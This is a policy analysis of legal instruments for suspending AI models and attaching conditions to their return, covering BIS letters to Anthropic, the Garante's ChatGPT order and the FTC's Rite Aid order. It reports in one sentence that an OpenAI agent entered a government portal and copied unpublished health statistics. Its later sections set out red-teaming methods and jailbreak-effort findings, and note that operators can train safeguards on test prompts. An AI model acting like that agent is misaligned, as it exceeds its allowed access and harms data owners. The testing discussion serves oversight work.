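A consent order is a settlement with legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, negotiates terms with a company, publishes them for comment and then makes them final. The order commonly lasts 20 years. Each violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate one. A company that signs usually gives up its right to appeal, although it can later ask the FTC to change the terms. If a court enters the settlement, a breach can also be contempt of court. Outsiders can read these orders but normally cannot enforce them.

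Consent orders take months to negotiate, so they suit the continuing conditions better than an urgent suspension. An authority could suspend the system under an emergency power, settle the pre-return conditions quickly, and make the operator agree to sign a consent order within, say, ninety days of the return. But the FTC can act only within its own remit, so Commerce could not simply have used the FTC's powers in June.

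An operator must get an operating permit, such as the one Cruise needed for its driverless cars in California, before it starts. The agency can limit where and how the system runs, and suspend the permit if the operator breaks the limits. The operator can usually ask for a hearing and then go to court. The heaviest sanction is often loss of the permit. If the permit expires, the agency also regains some of the leverage it lost when the system returned, because the operator must reapply and show that it has kept the conditions. US law requires no such permit for releasing a general-purpose AI model.

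A ministry that blocks a website or app usually directs its order at internet providers or app stores. The ministry needs no cooperation from the operator, so a block is easy to impose on a foreign company and to repeat. But the order places no duty on the operator, so enforcing any promises the operator makes to get the block lifted depends on the threat of another block. Whether fines or appeals are available varies by country, and a ministry may announce a block without publishing the order behind it. Determined users can often get around a block with a virtual private network.

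### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise need none. The mechanism has several steps:

1. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, decides that some exports carry an unacceptable risk. Under section 744.22(b) of its regulations, the risk is that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The item need not be on any list of controlled goods.
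2. BIS tells the company. The regulation allows a notice in the Federal Register, the government's public gazette, but also allows individual notice. That notice can even be oral, with a written version to follow within two working days.
3. The company must stop the exports concerned or apply for a licence. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", and Lutnick's letter expressly included these.
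4. If the company applies, BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on the application.
5. Exporting without the licence is a violation. Criminal penalties reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. Civil penalties reach $300,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more.
6. The requirement lasts until BIS changes or withdraws it.

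BIS can impose a licence requirement with fewer signatures than it needs to process a licence application, which requires other departments' approval. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that for is-informed letters, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process", according to S&P Global.

Publication is optional because the regulation treats individual notice as sufficient. Congress also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that requires agencies to give public notice and lets people challenge their decisions in court. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS exceeded its authority under the statute.

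The second of these arguments would have had some substance in June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on both section 744.22(b) and section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which covers interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 4817(b)(1) expressly mentions telling a person that a licence is required, so it plainly allows letters. But it applies to technologies identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment, and no public record shows that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 went through one. Without that ground, a ban on access for foreigners anywhere in the world would have to rest on section 744.22(b), a rule about military intelligence.

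It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers in the United States, while access to its abilities crosses the border. BIS once advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. But renting out chips is different from answering prompts with a model, and BIS could argue that a model's answers themselves transfer technology. No court ruled on this question before Anthropic's models returned.

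### The voluntary framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 offers a voluntary way to achieve some of the same aims. It directed agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Atlantic Council explains that the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are covered. Developers therefore can't check for themselves whether a model crosses the threshold.

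At the July hearing, Kessler was asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers tempted to skip the order's route now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model. So a company may volunteer partly because it has seen what happened to Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

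The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but did not say publicly what it contains, who has seen it or when companies will start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Developers who have not been shown the framework therefore do not know whether it specifies when BIS will resort to a letter.

### The objection to private letters

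Every company can learn what to avoid from a published rule, but a private letter only informs one company of what it has already done wrong, and the June letter barely did that. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the hearing that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Other developers could see that a jailbreak had led to a shutdown, but they could not learn how severe a jailbreak has to be, how much time they would get to repair it, or what evidence they would need to get their model restored.

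Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find out which of their tools and foreign employees could reach the two models, directly or through other software. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter of 3 August that buyers may turn to Chinese models if they come to think that a "black-box" process can cut off American ones without warning.

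Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that Commerce could end much of the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and the steps that would resolve it. It adds that Commerce may have to rely on one-off letters unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI. The second point seems right for June, when BIS had no published standard for model safeguards and could not have written one in an evening.

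The government's defence is that it needed to act quickly to protect national security. A letter can bind a company within hours, and publishing the details of a working jailbreak could help attackers use it. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Both points justify some secrecy, but less than the government maintained. BIS can also act quickly in public. On 15 November 2026 it released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. Such rules take effect before the public comments on them, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives an effective date four days after the release. BIS presumably spent much longer drafting the rule, so the comparison is imperfect. But it could have sent the June letter at once and published its criteria a few weeks later,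 leaving out the jailbreak.

The November rule also removed the export control on the weights of advanced models, which BIS had not been enforcing. BIS now has no control written specifically for models, so it would probably use a letter again if it wanted to stop one.

### Proposed reforms

The Atlantic Council proposes that Commerce publish criteria for restricting a model, including a severity threshold, a notice period and a way to appeal, and that Congress then write them into law. BIS would restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI, the government's testing centre. Emergency orders would expire after thirty days without new evidence, and congressional committees would receive the finding within forty-eight hours. The thirty-day limit would not have helped Anthropic, whose suspension ended within three weeks. A written finding would have been more useful because it would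 have shown whether the government had tested anything before acting.

Anthropic has drafted a bill under which only the Commerce Department could block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. On the public evidence, the June jailbreak would almost certainly not have met that test. Anthropic understandably favors this threshold, but a government with real though incomplete evidence of danger would struggle to meet it in time.

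A report that California's administration published on 16 November proposes letting state officials halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of human control, with court review afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and withdraw the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state legislature has not adopted any of these proposals.

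These two proposals differ mainly on whether the model stays on or off while a judge considers the evidence. Leaving it on could be disastrous if the government is right, but turning it off would seriously harm the operator and its customers if the government is wrong. Officials don't bear that harm, so they may be too quick to act. California's approach seems better for a true emergency, provided the review comes within days and the order expires if it doesn't.

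In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would allow emergency restrictions, subject to administrative review and limited judicial review, and would preserve constitutional claims, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to remain able to shut down their systems, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026) in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it remains unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

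Courts may not guarantee companies a hearing before an is-informed letter takes effect. At the end of September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and rejected the company's due-process claim. In August, a California court had struck down a parallel designation under a different statute as unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither case concerned export controls, and Anthropic is contesting the appeals court's decision. Still, a company would now find it harder to argue that the Constitution requires such a hearing.

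### What a promise in a letter lacks

If Anthropic quietly stopped reporting malicious activity to the government, it would break a commitment in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. It would not violate export law or face the heavy penalties for unlicensed exports, because the same letter withdrew the licence requirement. Commerce could complain or restore the requirement, which would risk cutting off every customer again, but it could not fine Anthropic for the missing reports. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, so a false report would be riskier for Anthropic than no report.

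Nobody else could enforce the commitment either. A customer harmed by an attack that Anthropic had failed to report could perhaps sue over the harm, and a member of Congress could ask questions. A competitor that had accepted stricter terms would not know the full terms Anthropic had agreed to, because only part of the letter is public. Under a GDPR order, by contrast, the authority can impose a fine and users have claims of their own.

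The informality let Commerce reach an agreement in less than three weeks, and Commerce can change its requests as the models change without amending a formal order. Anthropic may also share more when a disclosure cannot lead directly to a fine. BIS had no obvious better option. It can settle with companies that have broken export rules, on published terms and with suspended penalties, but it had not accused Anthropic of breaking any. The best remedy would be a power like the one in Article 93 to turn a company's offer into a binding decision, with a fine that expressly covers breaches of that decision.

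### Restrictions since October 2026

No second is-informed letter against an AI model had become public by early December 2026. The closest new US restriction concerns DeepSeek. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian federal agencies to stop buying the Chinese company's products and remove them from their systems, including third-party products developed using DeepSeek. The order dates from 24 July, and agencies can request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It suspends DeepSeek for one group of users, while the rest of the country can still use it.

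According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), Homeland Security explained its order by citing technical vulnerabilities and DeepSeek's obligations to the Chinese government, while the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar orders without giving reasons. An authority can evidently publish its reasons for a security order against an AI company when it chooses to.

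On 2 December, when the EU's ban on intimate images began, the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about "nudification" apps on their services. By then it had not publicly restricted or recalled any general-purpose model.

Australia has already had an AI incident but has no legal instrument for imposing conditions in response. In June an OpenAI agent got into a government portal and copied unpublished health statistics without breaking any current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. It plans a new regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. Ministers had hoped to introduce bills by the end of the year and pass them in early 2027, according to Infobae's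 *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Until the bills pass, Australia would have to rely on OpenAI's cooperation for any conditions it wanted to set after such an incident.

### The instruments compared

Fines in the EU rows are the higher of the two figures.

| Instrument | Who may enforce it | Is the text public? | Maximum penalty | Appeal | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
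| GDPR order | Data protection authority; users can sue over the underlying infringement | Often | €20 million or 4% of turnover | National courts | Authority lifts it or a court annuls it |
| AI Act, Article 79 (systems) | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Not always | €15 million or 3% for most duties; €35 million or 7% for banned practices | National courts, or EU courts for the AI Office | Operator corrects the fault, or the Commission rejects the measure |
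| AI Act, Article 93 (models) | Commission | No decision known yet | €15 million or 3% | EU courts | No fixed term |
| Consent order (FTC or court) | FTC, Justice Department or court | Yes | Over $50,000 per violation per day (FTC); contempt (court) | Usually waived; operator can ask for changes | Fixed term, commonly 20 years for the FTC |
| Operating permit | Issuing agency | Usually | Loss of the permit; fines vary | Hearing, then courts | Expiry, surrender or revocation |
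| Website or app block | Ministry, through internet providers or app stores | Often only the announcement | Renewed block; fines vary | Varies by country | Ministry lifts it |
| Is-informed letter | BIS; Justice Department for crimes | No, unless somebody releases it | 20 years and $1 million (criminal); $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction (civil) | No ordinary court review; constitutional claims remain | BIS withdraws it |
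| Promise in the letter of 30 June | Commerce alone | In part | None set; Commerce can bring back the licence requirement | None provided | No end date given |

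## Writing conditions that can be checked

Even a heavy fine is useless if the authority cannot show a breach, and whether it can depends largely on how it worded the condition. Anthropic's promise, in Lutnick's letter, to "work diligently" with the government has no measure, date or test, so it would be equally hard to prove that Anthropic had broken the promise or kept it.

### Results, design and process

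Most conditions concern a result, a design feature or a process. A result condition sets a measurable rate. A design condition requires the system to have some feature. A process condition requires the operator to run a test, file a report or set up a team. Suppose an authority wants to keep children under 13 off a chatbot. A result condition could require that no more than 2% of the under-13s in a trial get through sign-up. A design condition could require an age check at sign-up, and a process condition could require a yearly review of the age checks.

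A result condition addresses the harm itself and lets the operator use whatever fix works. Once both sides have agreed on a test, checking is mostly counting, but whoever runs the test has a lot of influence over the count. An operator can train its safeguard on the test prompts, leave out difficult ones, or publish a rate without the number of attempts. Anthropic's block rate of over 99% for its June classifier would fit one failure in 150 attempts, in which case the true failure rate could still be about 3%. An operator can also reach almost any block rate by blocking nearly everything, including legitimate requests. Numerical targets for AI systems seem to be rare, though the US government agreed on one with Meta for its advertising system.

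A design condition is the easiest to verify, because an inspector can open the website and look for the required feature. But the feature can achieve very little. For example, an age gate that accepts any birthday the user types would still meet a condition that only requires an age gate.

A process condition leaves documents that an inspector can read months later, and it suits risks that nobody knows how to measure yet. Because it produces documents, it is also the easiest kind of condition to meet only on paper. Operators can fail to produce even the documents. A 2010 order required Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, to run an information security programme. According to an FTC press release, the agency later alleged that Rite Aid had carried out many security assessments of its service providers orally and had no documents to back them up, even for providers it considered high-risk. A more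 common problem is probably that an operator files every report on time without changing how it works.

Combining different kinds of conditions helps. An age gate is a better condition if it comes with a trial and a limit on the share of children who may get past it. A yearly review is a better condition if the operator also has a deadline for fixing the problems found.

### The parts of a checkable condition

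Two people who distrust each other should be able to look at the same evidence and agree on whether the operator has met a condition. For that, the condition usually needs nine parts:

- The behaviour: what the system must do or stop doing, in terms an outsider can recognise. "Writes working exploit code" is usable, while "behaves unsafely" is not.
- The users and versions covered, including existing users and later models.
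- The measure, such as the share of attempts that succeed. A share of all attempts and a share of all users can give very different pictures of the same system.
- The threshold that separates a pass from a failure.
- The test method: who runs the test, how many attempts they make, and who chooses the prompts.
- The evidence owed. Dated logs and raw results allow somebody else to repeat the count, and a summary doesn't.
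- The date by which the operator must comply, and how often it must show that it still does.
- The person responsible, preferably by job title, so that the duty survives a resignation.
- The end date, or the event that ends the condition.

Simple design conditions need less detail because they are either met or not. An authority that doesn't know what a good rate is can also leave out the threshold at first, require the operator to measure the rate, and set the threshold later. It should at least fix a date for doing so, because its leverage falls once the system is back.

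### Later versions and changed safeguards

A condition that names one version has no effect once the operator replaces that version. Suppose an order requires "Model 4" to refuse requests for exploit code. If the operator releases Model 4.1, moves its users to it and retires Model 4, it has not violated the order, which now covers a product that nobody uses. This can happen without bad faith, because developers replace their models every few months. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 two months after Fable 5 returned to service.

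Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Classifiers, filters and access rules are mostly separate from the model, and the operator can change them in an afternoon. Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology classifier in August without releasing a new model. A condition that covered every future model but not the classifier would not have applied to that change.

An order can cover later versions of a system if it defines the system by what it does. The FTC's March 2024 *Decision and Order* on Rite Aid applies to "any machine-based system" that analyses data about people's bodies for security or surveillance, whatever the supplier or algorithm. An order can also cover a service instead of the model inside it. The Garante's demands of April 2023 apply to ChatGPT as a service, so OpenAI could not avoid them by changing the model. The demand for a notice about training expressly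 covers the service in all its forms, including the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

Neither approach deals fully with changed safeguards, because the condition has to apply to the change itself. An authority could write: "The operator must repeat the test in Annex A before it releases a new model in the service, or makes any change that could let through requests that the safeguards now block." The second half will cause arguments, because the operator is the first to decide whether a change could have that effect. It is safer to require notice of every change to the safeguards and a new test only for some of them, so that the authority learns about a change even if the operator has misjudged it.

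The phrase "future models" in Lutnick's letter is so broad that it covers everything Anthropic might release, including small models that could not do what alarmed the government. An authority could limit the condition to models that do at least as well as the suspended one on an agreed test of the dangerous ability. The condition should also cover companies that the operator controls and any company that buys the system.

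An end date matters more when a condition has wider coverage. Tests become outdated as prompts leak into training data and attackers find new methods, so an operator could spend years passing a test that no longer measures much. The condition can end on a fixed day or after a run of good results, such as four clean quarterly tests. Ending it after good results gives the operator a reason to do well, but also a reason to want easy tests. The ChatGPT order sets deadlines for starting each measure but none for ending it, so OpenAI cannot tell from the text whether it may ever drop the age gate.

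### The ChatGPT order

ChatGPT's return depended on OpenAI meeting the first seven of the Garante's nine demands. OpenAI wrote on 28 April, the day ChatGPT returned, that it had met them.

OpenAI's answers appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority fined the company €15 million. A Rome court annulled that decision in March 2026, almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The authority's findings of breach therefore have no legal force, but its record of the correspondence is still useful.

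| Point | Demand | Deadline | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice explaining the use of personal data for training, for users and non-users | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training |
| 2 | Provide a tool for objecting to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Web form for objections and erasure; email address |
| 3 | Provide a tool for correcting inaccurate personal data, or erasing it where correction is impossible | 30 April | Correction still under research; requests by email or the same form |
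| 4 | Put a link to the notice in the sign-up process and show it to existing users | 30 April | Links on the home, login and sign-up pages; a window for existing users |
| 5 | Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6 | If legitimate interest, let users opt out of training | 30 April | Opt-out form |
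| 7 | Add an age gate that excludes minors by stated age | 30 April | Refused under-13s; admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed a parent's consent |
| 8 | Submit a plan for verifying age | 31 May; roll-out to start by 30 September | Listed five options on 31 May; chose a contractor in September |
| 9 | Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Newspaper interview, notices in two newspapers, web page, planned video |

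Anybody with a browser could check points 2, 4 and 6. Point 3 was also visible from outside, but a request form doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's statements about people are wrong. In its 2024 decision, the Garante considered this inaccuracy far from solved. By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment, so the Garante passed the question of accuracy to the Irish authority. An authority that may lose jurisdiction could ask the operator in advance to accept the same condition from whichever authority takes over, though the operator may well refuse.

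The Garante later objected that OpenAI had not shown why it did not need consent, and OpenAI replied that point 5 of the order had not required it to. OpenAI seems to be right about the wording, because the order mentions only the company's own assessment "from an accountability perspective". The Garante also had to ask for the assessment, in October 2023, and received an undated document, which it argued could not show that OpenAI had chosen its legal basis before the suspension. One more sentence in the order, requiring a dated assessment with reasons by 30 April, would have avoided at least the argument about consent.

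Point 7 required a gate that kept out everyone who gave an age under 18, and the Garante privacy press release on the order repeated this. OpenAI's gate let in teenagers who ticked a box confirming parental consent. The authority welcomed OpenAI's measures, then pressed it for the age verification and the campaign it had not yet delivered, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The authority may have accepted the looser gate because point 8 allows minors in with a parent's consent. The order therefore set two different rules for a 15-year-old, and OpenAI applied the looser one from the start.

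The plan under point 8 had to be "suitable" for keeping out children under 13, and minors without a parent's consent. On 31 May OpenAI sent a list of options, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit card checks and a third-party verifier. The Garante replied on 22 June that the company had to choose for itself by September. On 29 September OpenAI named a contractor, Yoti, and three methods, one of which estimates a user's age from a selfie with an error of 1.79 years. With that error, some 12-year-olds and even some 11-year-olds could pass for 13. But the order set no maximum error, so neither side could use it to decide whether the tool was good enough.

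The roll-out of age verification only had to "start" by 30 September. In November OpenAI reported that it had replaced some of the methods after a short trial, which probably counts as a start. It later argued that no law required age verification and that it had met points 7 and 8 voluntarily. A company that considers its compliance voluntary may feel free to stop at any time, which is another reason to specify how long a condition lasts.

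Point 9 was the only demand in its order that the Garante found OpenAI had disobeyed. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported an interview with its chief technology officer in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, paid space in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and a page on its website. It also proposed a video, made with the Garante and published through the Garante's channels. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages. In June the Garante replied that it lacked the information to judge the campaign's impact and that the plans fell below its expectations. OpenAI blamed the short deadline, its budget and its small staff, and suggested that at worst it had misread the order.

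The requirement for prior agreement was easy to check, and OpenAI did not meet it. The list of media was also clear, and on 15 May the campaign included no radio or television. But the order did not specify how many people the campaign had to reach, for how long, or what audience figures OpenAI had to supply. The Garante could have required, say, ten broadcasts on national channels over two weeks and the broadcasters' audience data a month later.

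The 15 May deadline also weakened point 9. In 2024 the Garante rated the breach as serious partly because, it wrote, ChatGPT's return had depended on the order. But the operative part of the 2023 order lifted the limitation once OpenAI had met points 1 to 7, without requiring point 9. By 15 May ChatGPT had been back for more than two weeks, and the Garante could only threaten a fine or a new limitation. It could have kept more leverage by requiring OpenAI to have an agreed script and book airtime before 30 April, then run the broadcasts afterwards.

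### The Rite Aid order

The FTC's order on Rite Aid bans a facial recognition system and sets the conditions that any later use must meet. The FTC (2023) filed a version that needed the Bankruptcy Court's approval on 19 December 2023, and issued the final order on 5 March 2024. It had accused the company of unfair practices in its use of the technology and of violating the 2010 order. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the charges.

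The ban on facial recognition in Rite Aid's shops, pharmacies and online stores lasts five years. The order lasts at least 20. If the company had wanted to use the technology in 2030, it would have had to meet these terms without any new negotiation:

- Before use, Rite Aid must assess the risks in writing and test the system under conditions that closely match real use. It must measure how often the system is wrong, and whether errors vary by race, sex, age or disability.
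- It must repeat the assessment and the test at least every twelve months.
- It must record for each match whether the match was wrong and what the staff did about it.
- Every month it must review its collection of stored faces and remove any image linked to two or more wrong results.
- It must tell customers when it adds them to that collection, acknowledge a complaint within seven days and answer it within another thirty.

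Under the order, Rite Aid must also not use a system, or must stop using it, if the company lacks reliable scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. The same applies if the company has reason to believe that errors are putting customers at risk of serious harm and has not promptly removed the risk. This matters for the leverage problem because the company must switch the system off without the FTC having to suspend it, and the FTC could seek penalties for every day the company failed to do so.

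The FTC had already dealt with thin evidence from a company before Rite Aid, so the new order's terms on evidence are strict. The chief executive must certify compliance every year. The order names the chief executive at the time and sets a rule for who signs after he leaves. The company's detailed report after the first year must be sworn under penalty of perjury. FTC staff can demand further sworn reports or records within 14 days, and can pose as customers without warning.

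The 20-year term restarts whenever the government files a court complaint alleging a violation, so an operator still has a reason to comply in year 19. If the court dismisses the complaint, the original end date applies.

The order's most important gap is that it sets no number for "likely to be accurate" and leaves unclear what such a number would measure. Suppose 10,000 people walk into a shop and one of them is on the watch list. If the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about ten false alarms and at best one correct alert. It will have judged 99.9% of the shoppers correctly, but about ten out of eleven alerts will be wrong. Rite Aid could cite the first figure and the FTC the second. The order requires the company to measure its rate of inaccurate "outputs", a term that includes matches and alerts but seems broad enough to cover findings of no match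 too.

The order also leaves a gap for software updates. It requires a test before deployment and one each year, so an update made just after an annual test might go untested for almost twelve months. A general duty to adjust the programme when circumstances change may cover such updates, but Rite Aid would decide when it applied. The information security provisions are stricter, because an outside assessor must examine any safeguard that the company changes midway through a reporting period. The order requires no outside assessor for facial recognition, and Rite Aid would have tested its own system.

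Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, years before the ban would have ended, so these terms may never be tested in practice. The order is good evidence of what conditions an authority can write in advance, but it doesn't show whether a company would comply with them.

### Rewriting a vague promise

Take an invented case. A regulator has suspended a chatbot because a jailbreak makes it write working exploit code. The company promises that it "will fix the vulnerability and monitor misuse". It could keep that promise by adding a filter for one phrase and asking an employee to glance at the logs. Four clauses would do better:

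1. Before the chatbot returns, a tester approved by the regulator sends it 500 prompts that use the reported jailbreak or variants of it. The company has not seen the prompts. The chatbot may write working exploit code in response to no more than one. The tester gives the regulator every prompt and answer.
2. The company must pass the same test with new prompts before it puts a new model in the chatbot or loosens the safeguards. The regulator has ten working days to run the test. If it has not done so by then, the company may go ahead.
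3. Every month the company reviews 1,000 randomly chosen conversations in which users asked about software vulnerabilities. By the tenth of the next month it reports how many contained working exploit code. It keeps the conversations for six months so that the regulator can check 50 of them itself.
4. If the company learns of another jailbreak that makes the chatbot write working exploit code, it tells the regulator within 72 hours. Within 14 days it either blocks the jailbreak or switches off code-writing.

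The company's head of security signs each report. Clauses 2 to 4 end two years after the return.

| Clause | Cost to the company | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test before return | More days offline; a safeguard that fails far less than 1% of the time | Finding and paying a tester; 500 unseen prompts |
| 2. Later versions | Up to ten working days' delay for each release | A tester on call for two years |
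| 3. Monthly review | About 83 hours of skilled work a month, at five minutes a conversation | About four hours a month to check 50 conversations |
| 4. New jailbreaks | Reporting its own failures; possibly losing a popular feature | Staff who can judge a technical report quickly |

The numbers in clause 1 are stricter than they look. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the rate is lower. But a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5% would still fail the test about 70% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 0.1%. A larger test would be fairer to a decent safeguard, but it would cost the regulator more. The calculation assumes that the tester's prompts resemble what attackers would try, and determined attackers will adapt to the safeguard.

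Clause 3 has a similar limit. If a sample of 1,000 conversations about vulnerabilities contains no exploit code, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. On a chatbot with a million such conversations a month, up to 3,000 could still be harmful. The company also decides which conversations count as about vulnerabilities, and a narrow definition would lower the number of harmful ones counted. The regulator could sample from all conversations instead, but then strangers would read many more users' messages, and reviewers would spend most of their time on unrelated conversations.

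The company would probably fight hardest over clause 2, because it releases new versions often and competitors that were never suspended face no such delay. The ten-day limit is meant to make the clause tolerable, since without it the regulator could hold up a release indefinitely by doing nothing. But the limit also weakens the clause when the regulator is short of staff, because any release it fails to test in time goes ahead. A regulator that can't keep a tester on call would do better to require notice of every change and test only the ones that worry it.

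## Testing the correction and returning in stages

The chatbot in the invented case must pass a test of 500 unseen prompts before it returns. Passing would show that the reported jailbreak and its close variants have mostly stopped working, but not whether an unrelated jailbreak still produces the same exploit code or whether the new filter refuses half of what ordinary programmers ask. The regulator should test for both before the return, while it has the most leverage, and it will need more than one set of prompts.

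### Rerunning the fault and attacking afresh

The easiest test is to rerun the reported fault. The tester should send the prompts that led to the suspension to both the corrected system and the old version, with the same settings, and count the failures. If the old version doesn't fail, the tester hasn't reproduced the fault, and a clean result on the new version doesn't show that the correction worked. The operator therefore has to keep a working copy of the old version, and an order can require that. Anthropic says CAISI had both sets of Fable 5's safeguards, so CAISI could have made this comparison, but nobody has published block rates for the two.

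An operator can pass a rerun of the reported prompts by training its classifier on them, so the tester also needs to try the same requests reworded, translated, or spread over several messages. Anthropic's figure of over 99% covered only the technique in the Amazon report. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a later paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

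*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then try it on other companies' models. That would show whether the suspended system is any worse than the models still on the market. In June, the only public comparison of this kind came from Anthropic.

Jailbreaks that anyone can find online make a useful minimum test. FAR.AI's methodology report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), defines a minimal standard that requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a designated set of these jailbreaks. Several leading models do not yet meet it.

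In a fresh attack, independent testers try whatever they like to get the forbidden output, and the main result is how much effort it took. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could measure this:

1. Experts on the danger in question write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Each member of a red team, a group that attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses, tries to get the requests answered, in any order and with any input.
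3. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
4. It doesn't ban testers' accounts, because bans would interrupt the search. It adds to each tester's time what a ban would have cost.
5. It plots, for each tester, the number of requests answered against the time spent.

Requiring that nobody be able to jailbreak a model would keep every model off the market. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. An authority can therefore require that a jailbreak take a minimum amount of effort, for example that three experts given 100 hours each fail to obtain working exploit code.

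The right number of hours is hard to choose. In April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, CNAS reports. Before Fable 5's launch, AISI jailbroke the model for single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic maintains that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and CNAS does not describe AISI's as universal. Still, a threshold of 1,000 hours would probably have kept both models offline, although AISI's specialists are far more skilled than most attackers.

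The people who attack the correction should not be the people who built it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends using another internal team or outside partners to avoid shared blind spots. An internal team may be enough for a developer testing its own product, but it isn't enough for an authority, because the team's employer loses money every day the system stays off.

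### Who chooses the prompts and who sees the results

The tester or the authority should choose the prompts and keep them from the operator until the test is over. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI says governments need their own tests because models learn widely distributed ones. Scale built a set of 600 realistic, ambiguous chemistry questions with CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Models often answered questions even after flagging them as potentially dangerous, which a test of openly harmful requests would probably have missed.

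Test prompts pass through the operator's servers during the test and don't stay secret for long, so the tester should write new ones for each round. The operator should be able to dispute the grading afterwards, since it may be right that an answer graded harmful appears in any textbook.

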